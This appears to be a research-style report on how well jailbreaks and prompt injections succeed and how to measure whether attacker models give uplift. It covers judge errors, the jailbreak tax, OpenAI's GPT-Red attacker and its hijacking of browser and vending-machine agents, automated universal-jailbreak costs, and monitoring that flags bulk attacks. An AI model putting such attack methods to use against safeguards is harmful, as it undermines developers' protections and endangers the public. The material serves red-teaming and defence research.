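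That reasoning assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with every attacker and target, which it may not. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets each comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts successes for one target and undercounts them for the other. Two real judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Some attacks also cause targets to produce made-up answers, which common judges tend to count as successes. If stronger attackers elicit longer and more plausible made-up answers, their scores could rise for that reason alone.

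The more times an attacker tries, the more likely a judge is to record at least one false success. On the 20 hardest requests in Biroli's study, only 2 of the 97 labelled replies that Granite Guardian alone had counted as successes were harmful, and its false alarms made up about 1.4% of all replies. If such errors were independent, Granite Guardian would record at least one success in 100 tries 76% of the time, even against a target that never complied.

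A judge's performance in one study also doesn't reliably predict its performance in another. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled replies, and it caught 97% of the harmful ones. In Biroli's audit, it caught 30% of the known harmful replies. Gao also tested three small chat models as judges. They caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, though better instructions might have improved their results.

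Newer and larger judges disagree as well. For the comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) had five recent models from five companies judge the same 6,840 apparent successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of them and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Franco counted a jailbreak only if four of the five judges agreed, and under that rule Fable 5.1 was easier to break than the older Opus 4.8. If one or two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have ranked as easier to break. Fable 5 was the hardest to break however many votes were required.

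Judging may be easier when the target is an agent, because a log records its actions. In *SynChain* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 such logs.

### Whether a jailbroken model still gives able help

Even when the judge is right, the answer may be poor. A judge can usually tell that an answer is detailed and on topic, but it may not know whether the answer is correct. Some jailbreaks also make the target worse at the task, for instance because it has to cope with a long and convoluted input. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax and measure it with questions that have known answers:

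jailbreak tax = 1 − (score with the jailbreak ÷ score without it)

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Anthropic models using 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug-bounty programme or for specialist red-teaming organisations. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would do the same. The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks.

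| Model | Score without a jailbreak | Average score with a jailbreak | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The tax is a share of each model's score. In percentage points, Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.1. About two-thirds of the Opus loss came from one benchmark on DNA cloning, where its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, its average tax was 3.5%. Multiple-choice scores understate the damage somewhat, because even a model that can't work out the answers will guess some correctly.

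Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. Someone who gets past a stronger model's safeguards can therefore expect better help, since the jailbreak can't be relied on to erase that model's advantage. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing a model's performance when they argue that it is safe to deploy.

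But the experiment cannot show whether frontier attackers cause more breaches, because no attacker model took part. Zhu and colleagues tested the same 28 jailbreaks on different targets, and none of the jailbreaks needed a language model to construct it.

They also don't show how high the tax is when an attacker model writes the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, found taxes of over 90% for some attacks in which a language model rewords the request. Those attacks targeted older models, and the tax may have shrunk since, as it did across the Claude models. Until someone repeats the test with current attackers and targets, an attacker model could have a high success rate and still get answers of little use.

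Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers either. Several of the jailbreaks that often evade them lower the target's performance by about a third. But one automated attack evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's benchmark performance at maximum effort by only about 2%.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended, agentic biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question benchmarks. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance. If serious harm takes many steps, agentic tests are more relevant than question benchmarks,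 but so far there is much less evidence from them.

### What a study must report

To correct for false alarms, Gao suggests simply multiplying the reported success rate by the share of counted successes that are real. This doesn't account for successes the judge misses. When a request counts as a success if any one of many tries is judged successful, researchers also need to check what share of the counted requests, rather than replies, were real successes.

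Other problems need better reporting from the start. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 13 attacks and five defences and found that broader measures often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone. An attack might score well once and then fail to reproduce, for example. Chouldechova, Nguyen and Gao and their colleagues all recommend fuller reporting. Combined with the definition of uplift as a gain over the best alternative, their advice suggests a minimum. Before its figure can support a claim that an attacker model gives uplift, a study should report:

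- what it counts as a success, which requests it used, and how often the target complies when someone repeats them unchanged for the same number of tries
- how many tries each attacker had, when it stopped, what the tries cost, and whether the rate counts requests or replies
- how the judge compares with human labels on a sample of the study's own replies, with false alarms and misses listed separately for each attacker and target
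- how well the best available alternative does, such as an older model, a published jailbreak or a skilled person, with the same target, tries and judge
- how good the resulting help is, compared with what the attacker could get without the breach
- how much the results vary when the researchers repeat the whole experiment.

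## Attackers trained for the task, and agents that do attack research

Most of the attacker models described so far were general-purpose models that researchers instructed to attack. A developer can also train a model specifically for attacking, as Perez and colleagues did on a small scale in 2022 and OpenAI has since done on a very large scale. How much this training adds matters for uplift. If an attacker model's skill comes mostly from general ability, anyone who can use a new frontier model gets a better attacker. If it comes mostly from special training, ordinary access helps much less, and the bigger worry is that a specially trained attacker might leak or someone else might build one.

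### The attacker for the Atlas browser

In late 2025, OpenAI built an attacker model to find prompt injections against the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success over repeated attacks. The attacker got the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. Neither OpenAI's human red-teamers nor outsiders had reported some of the kinds of attack it found. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

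OpenAI published no success rates for this attacker. After each practice attempt, the attacker could read the target's private reasoning, which an outsider could not do. OpenAI was counting on that advantage to find weaknesses before criminals did. The company argued that attackers of this kind improve whenever the underlying model does, but it did not compare attackers built on weaker and stronger models. It also conceded that prompt injection, like online fraud, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

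### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced a much larger project, GPT-Red, in July 2026. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of target models learn at the same time by competing.

OpenAI explains in *GPT-Red* that the attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data. It earns nothing if it cheats by changing something that a real outsider could not control. The targets earn rewards for resisting the attack and for finishing their user's task. A target rewarded only for resisting could do well by refusing to do anything.

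In a smaller trial of the same approach, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist its current attacks, then recovered when the attacker found new ones. But later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, so the attacker was improving overall, not just adapting to the target's latest defenses.

OpenAI gives no absolute figure for the computing power used to train GPT-Red, but says it was roughly as much as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models used. According to OpenAI, that makes it the largest safety training run anyone has described. Separately, OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about a month on a thousand of them. Very few attackers could afford either project, but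 a thief who copied the finished GPT-Red would avoid most of its cost, which comes from training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys.

### What the 84% and the 13% count

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. In its *GPT-Red* announcement, the company reports that the attacking model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

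The human attacks came from 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and competed for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan and its partners describe the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, and its conditions differed from GPT-Red's in some respects. OpenAI does not state some of GPT-Red's other conditions.

| Condition | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
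|---|---|---|
| Tries before submitting | Several allowed, divided among 13 targets as each person chose | Several allowed, number not stated |
| Information about the task | The whole conversation up to the attack | Usually the user's last message and the text it could replace |
| Feedback after a try | The target's response | Sometimes a full record of the target's actions, with probabilities for each word |
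| Hiding the attack from the user | Required in most scenarios | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning | Switched off | Not stated |

The entries for GPT-Red's information and feedback describe its usual conditions, and OpenAI does not specify which of them applied in this test. People also had less time with this target than with most others, because the competition included GPT-5.1 only in the second of its two main waves. The two sides did not have the same information, and there is no sign that OpenAI gave them equal numbers of tries.

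It is also unclear what the 13% refers to. The announcement presents it as a share of scenarios, but even the most robust model in the competition, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of its scenarios. The 13% also can't be their success rate per attempt, because the highest such rate for any model was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI used its own copy of the competition, perhaps with different scenarios or grading, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

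In the paper, OpenAI describes both figures as average attack success rates and says it removed the human attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one. The 13% may therefore be the average success rate of individual saved human attacks run against GPT-5.1. If so, OpenAI is comparing an average human attack, possibly written for a different target, with the attack GPT-Red chose after practising on GPT-5.1. An average also reveals little about how well experts do. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, and a company worried about a determined attacker would want to know how GPT-Red compares with them.

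OpenAI warns that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who might find kinds of attack that it would miss. The 84% figure is impressive evidence of what GPT-Red can do, but much weaker evidence of a sixfold advantage over human red-teamers.

GPT-Red's success rate also depends on the target. GPT-5.1 had substantial training against prompt injection, but it came out before OpenAI started training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the same setting.

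### General ability and special training

An ordinary GPT-5.5 was also tested against GPT-5.1. When it wrote a single attack without access to the target, its success rate was about the same as the human figure. It did significantly better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from the chance to practise, not from GPT-Red's training. The size of that part is uncertain because OpenAI shows the intermediate results only in a graph, without stating the numbers. OpenAI does report that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of practice attempts, and that GPT-Red tended to practise more.

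In a separate experiment, an attacker without special training also improved with practice. It succeeded more often when it saw the result of each try before making the next than when it made the same number of independent tries, and this advantage tended to grow with the number of tries.

The most direct comparison of general ability with special training used ten data-theft scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-Red's training. The target was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 had the same tools, and each attempted the full set three times, starting afresh each time. Within each attempt, they could work on the scenarios in any order and apply what they learned from one to the next. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones and needed less text.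 OpenAI again published only a graph, with no counts in the text, so readers can't tell exactly how large GPT-Red's advantage was.

GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so the two attackers had the same underlying model, and this comparison is much cleaner than the one with people. It suggests that a general-purpose frontier model can already find the easier prompt injections and that special training helps most with the difficult ones. GPT-Red might therefore add little for an attacker who needs only one way into a weakly protected agent, but a lot for one who has to get past a well-protected agent.

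Other factors could explain some of the difference. OpenAI does not report whether the ordinary GPT-5.5 still had its refusal training, although it used a model without refusals as the attacker in other experiments. If GPT-5.5 was reluctant to attack, the comparison partly measures willingness as well as skill. GPT-Red had also practised extensively against OpenAI's own models, so some of its skill may come from knowing their weaknesses. When OpenAI trained an early version against nine targets, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. OpenAI reports no tests of GPT-Red against other companies' models, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would carry over.

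OpenAI also did not give the same training to a weaker model. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether a better starting model would have produced a better attacker, or whether enough training could turn a mediocre model into a strong one. If it could, a company whose models rank low on a general exam could still have an excellent attacker.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. It had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it announced the result.

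This is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score, because the attacks worked on a system that real customers were using. It is weak evidence of uplift, because neither a person nor an ordinary GPT-5.5 attempted the same job. The attacker also had a close copy of the machine, which was a considerable advantage. An outsider would have had to build one or practise on the real machine, where the owner might notice.

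### What GPT-5.6 gained from the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models safer. It trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's prompt injections, much as it had trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading version, then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (the kind that users write themselves). On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of such attacks, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4% of the time against GPT-5.6.

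OpenAI also checked whether these gains came from GPT-5.6 treating everything as suspect. It found no loss in the model's general abilities or in its compliance with legitimate requests.

Training against a strong attacker also seems to make a model more robust than training against a weak one. OpenAI trained copies of a smaller model, each against a different attacker. One attacker wrote attacks without testing them, another could test them first, and a third kept learning through self-play. The copy that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. A model that could be used to attack other people's systems can therefore help its owner make their own systems safer, if the owner gets to use it first.

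Third-party attacks, which OpenAI calls indirect prompt injections, remain harder to stop. OpenAI added results for them in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on 3.77% of them, about 75 times its failure rate on direct attacks. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94%. If tries were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance on each would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. The tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so the rates for a complete system should be lower.

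It is harder to establish whether GPT-5.6 is as robust against other attackers. GPT-Red finished its training against models up to GPT-5.5 before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, so it had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. The dips and recoveries in the smaller trial suggest that GPT-Red would find new weaknesses if OpenAI resumed its training against GPT-5.6. An outside attacker could also use methods that GPT-Red had not learned. The 0.05% is a fair measure of how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 probably resists other attackers less well.

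Several other tests used attacks or tasks that GPT-5.6 had not trained on.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The settings, but not the attacker | 0.05% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and task types | Stronger attacks, or unfamiliar tasks | 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the test |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attacks and who wrote them | 0%, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

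For the tests in the middle row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset in each area of work and left agentic coding out of the training entirely. The failure rate of up to almost half is much higher than 0.05%, but OpenAI picked these attacks because they were hard, and grading mistakes keep even a perfect model from a perfect score. GPT-5.6 did better than earlier OpenAI models on every one of these tests, so its training carried over to new attacks and tasks, though far from completely.

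The perfect score against human attacks is limited evidence of GPT-5.6's robustness, because the attacks date from 2025 and nobody wrote them for that model. When the competition's organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on other models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an easy target, worked on Opus. Most attacks in this collection come from easy targets, so it is a poor test of a strong model. People who could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6's responses would probably do better.

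Gray Swan's own benchmark comes closer to an outside test. Sol's score of 27.0% over 15 attempts shows that it is still vulnerable, but GPT-6 Astra's much lower score suggests that OpenAI's models have kept improving against attacks from outside the company.

There is less evidence that the benefits extend from prompt injection to jailbreaks that request harmful help. GPT-Red had relatively little practice with such jailbreaks, long conversations or images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions of Sol and Luna that the company released in ChatGPT that August, describes their resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks as comparable to that of recent predecessors. OpenAI ran the test at the lowest reasoning setting, without its production classifiers, and called the results directional, but they are consistent with GPT-Red's limited practice in these areas. A developer that wants the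 same gains against jailbreaks will probably have to train against jailbreaks separately.

### Models as attack researchers

GPT-Red looks for inputs that make a particular model misbehave. Security researchers also do slower work, in which they study a published defence, find the flaw in its design and write a program that exploits it. A model that could do this well would reduce both the time and the expertise an attacker needs.

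In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on that job, using defences for image-recognition systems. These systems can mistake a cat for a dog after someone makes tiny changes to the picture, and hundreds of papers have proposed ways to prevent this. The agent gets the code of a defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each one. It succeeds if the defended system's accuracy falls below half its original level. A program can count the wrong answers, so the results avoid the arguments over judges that complicate jailbreak research.

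Carlini and colleagues collected realistic defences by narrowing more than 600,000 research papers to 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of that code would not run, even after hours of work. The remaining 46 papers provided 51 working defences. They added 24 exercise-style defences from an online course, which use real ideas from the literature but have much simpler code.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real research defences broken |
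|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is a little uncertain, because an early version of the paper reports six successes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and nine in another. On either count, Opus 4 did much better on the real defences, although the two models were almost level on the exercises. Testing only on the exercises would have missed most of the improvement. Simplified tests of attacks on language models could mislead in the same way.

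Software engineering was a large part of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences, and for 20 of the 40 it failed to break, it never got the code working in a form it could attack. None of the models in the early version broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain. These failures came more from poor programming and a lack of persistence than from a lack of insight into security, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. The published scores appear to stop at Opus 4, a model from 2025, so the 37% may understate what current models can do.

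More capable models were not always better attackers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini each broke three of the real defences, while the older GPT-4o broke five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse with its reasoning mode switched on. Hagendorff and colleagues found the reverse for jailbreaks, where the one attacker without reasoning did badly. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier evidence that reasoning models need differently designed agents. If so, the scores partly measure how well the agent software suited each model.

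General coding agents built by other researchers broke none of the defences. The successful agent divided the job into the stages an expert would follow, so some of the expertise came from Carlini and colleagues. A novice using the same model with a general coding agent would have broken none of them either. The specialised agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run, depending on the model. At the higher price, trying it on all 51 real defences would cost about $190, so an attacker with many possible targets could profit from it even though it fails most of the time.

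The benchmark differs from an attack on a deployed chatbot in that the agents could inspect the defence's code and run it as often as they liked, while someone attacking a commercial model can do neither. Specialists also consider defences of this kind easy to break, and have refuted more than 30 published ones. Some of those refutations may have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the relevant paper did not noticeably help it. Carlini and colleagues regard the task as a minimum test, since they think a model that cannot break a simple image defence is unlikely to work out for itself how to defeat a more advanced AI system.

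Research on language models has begun to find similar abilities, again in agents that start from human work. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents that could consult a library of more than 30 earlier methods improved on the best published attacks against two open-weight models.

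## Expert tests of deployed safeguards

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a model on its own or behind only some of its defences. Someone who attacks a commercial product faces refusal training, classifiers and monitoring together, and the developer can change any of them overnight. The best public evidence on such systems comes from specialists whom developers invite to attack them. The most prominent of these specialists work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023.

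### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Finding these jailbreaks has become harder, though. AISI tried to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new jailbreak and took over seven hours, which is about 40 times as long but still only about one working day.

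The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it isn't the rate at which safeguards in general are improving. It also compares two different tasks, applying a known attack and inventing a new one. If somebody had already published an attack that worked on the second model, the expert might have needed only ten minutes there too. The seven hours were spent finding a new jailbreak, and anyone who gets hold of it later can use it in much less time, until the developer patches it.

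The improvement is also uneven. In his 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", but rough measurement alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

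AISI gives two reasons why biology is better defended. Some safeguards, such as extra classifiers, cover only one subject, and developers have concentrated on biology. Fewer harmless requests may also resemble biological misuse than resemble other kinds of misuse, so a developer can block more requests without annoying customers.

### Ability and resistance in the target

AISI found little relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It used data from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. Models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097).

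R² is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so differences in ability account for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its robustness by only about 5%.

The correlation is the square root of R², or about 0.31. Davies described the trend as positive, so the more capable models did slightly better on average. But it would take roughly 40 models to distinguish a correlation of 0.31 from chance at the usual 5% level.

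This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Panfilov and colleagues, whose curve for the same relationship accounted for 83% of the variation. However, they excluded four early Llama models that did not fit, and their targets ranged from tiny open-weight models to o3. Such a wide range of ability tends to raise R². Their attackers were also language models, many of them weak, while AISI's were people. Against skilled people, a target's general ability seems to matter much less than the money and effort its developer has spent on protecting it, which is also AISI's explanation. A capable model could even be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it is much less capable.

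The 0.097 figure concerns only the target. AISI's comparison did not vary the attacker's ability, so the figure can't show whether a more capable attacker model has an advantage.

### GPT-5.5 and the Fable models

Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies had quoted for harms outside biology, so cybersecurity safeguards may have started to catch up with those for biology, although the tests were different.

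OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. Other outside experts had also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from their work. This result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one.

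The same system card shows the value of several layers of safeguards. In tests on biological misuse, persistent experts could get the model to give answers it should have refused, but the classifier identified the high-priority cases.

The evidence on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes interim findings from AISI on the model's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyber-attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

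AISI warned against concluding that Fable 5 was much harder to break than GPT-5.5. It had little time and was still adapting its methods to long tasks, so the hours it spent on Fable 5 are not comparable with the hours it spent on other models. AISI was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers did not last that long for single questions, and AISI's interim findings do not establish whether they would for complete tasks.

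On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This is consistent with AISI's findings only under a strict definition like the one in the system card, where a universal jailbreak must unblock most or all cyber tasks. AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks. Anthropic also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the update that followed the US order on Fable 5, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the center's view, and it doesn't include testing hours or success rates.

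The largest test of these defences mostly targeted Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to those on Fable 5. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a public bug bounty on that model, which had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5. Anthropic believes these took on the order of 1,000 hours, but that is only 36 seconds per attempt, so the estimate is probably rough. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attacks succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks. A private competition against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none worked.

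Anthropic gives several reasons to be cautious about these results. Participants had to use a set interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not go back a step after being blocked. The private competition was also short and open only to people who had passed verification.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports similar results for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, an Anthropic contractor, spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another contractor, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts, some automated, and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

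AISI took no part in testing the new model before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. If that continues, AISI's record of how long each model takes to break will be hard to extend, and the public will depend more on testers whom the developers choose and pay. Developers would also lose findings like the universal jailbreak described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which government testers found and which led the company to do more than patch a single weakness.

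### Cheap automation and the flags it raises

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which AISI published in February 2026, reports a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's. AISI attributes the attack's success to its algorithm rather than to a powerful attacker model, so an attacker can automate this work without a frontier model.

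In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four commercial models under identical conditions, using an automated toolkit built from known kinds of attack. It estimated what an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

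| Target | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cybersecurity, $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

When an attack costs only $58, a better attacker model could save little money. It might make a real difference against Fable 5 or Sol, where the cheap method failed. A frontier attacker model is therefore most likely to provide uplift against the best-defended systems, but an attacker can avoid these systems if a weaker competitor would give equally useful help.

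The prices also leave out the work of developing the method. AISI's attack took months of research. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply the attack to Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions. A frontier model might help an attacker more with this research than with writing individual jailbreaks. Coding agents improved on published attacks in *Claudini*, which is some evidence for this, but they were attacking open-weight models.

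Automated attacks also tend to generate many flagged requests. AISI's attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans, and AISI notes that so many flagged requests would probably get an ordinary account banned.

Account bans could make the attack much more expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries, the company banned each account after 100 flags, and each account cost $5 to replace. The attack would use up 3,300 accounts, which would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries. The attacker would also have to open thousands of accounts without anyone noticing that they were connected.

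AISI recommends monitoring across many requests because it doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the attack. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one attacker without cutting off the business's other users. Both companies have added defences specifically against AISI's attack.

Monitoring is less effective against an attacker who needs few tries, so it could make frontier models more useful to attackers relative to cheap automation, even though it makes every attack harder. To find out whether it does, testers would need to count how many flags each kind of attacker sets off before its first success, but AISI's and Anthropic's published results give hours, queries and success rates instead.

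### What the testers' own AI added

Testers use AI and other automated tools, but their reports seldom explain how much these helped. AISI gives the experts' hours for its 40-fold comparison but doesn't list their tools. For Fable 5, it mentions both manual and automated methods. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes AISI's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions to an unnamed chatbot, which eventually gave instructions it had at first refused. None of these accounts names an attacker model.

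Anthropic's two system cards have more detail.

| Test | AI on the attacking side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Participants could consult other models | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's own test of Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | A second, less capable model | Exploits in four sessions, none from Fable 5.1 alone |
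| Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 | Shade, an attacker trained on many kinds of red-teaming | Useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |

Anthropic's own test is the most informative of these because it used the same attacker against every target. The attacker, Opus 4.7, had up to 400 turns per run. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. The drop is strong evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were better at stopping this attacker. But we can't tell from this test whether a stronger attacker would have done better against Fable 5, or a weaker one just as well.

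Even the successful 5% may not have given an attacker anything new. Anthropic chose tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Anyone with the attacker model, an Opus 4.7 without refusal training, could usually have used it to do the tasks instead of attacking Fable 5.

On a harder task, a test using the Firefox browser, the model behind Fable 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials without safeguards, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability would give a large uplift, but one that unlocked only simpler help would give little, particularly since most versions of Fable 5 pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8 anyway.

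In the four Trajectory Labs sessions that ended with an exploit, the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well unaided. If that is right, Fable 5.1 contributed almost nothing. Anthropic could support its claim by publishing the weaker model's results on the same tasks without Fable 5.1.

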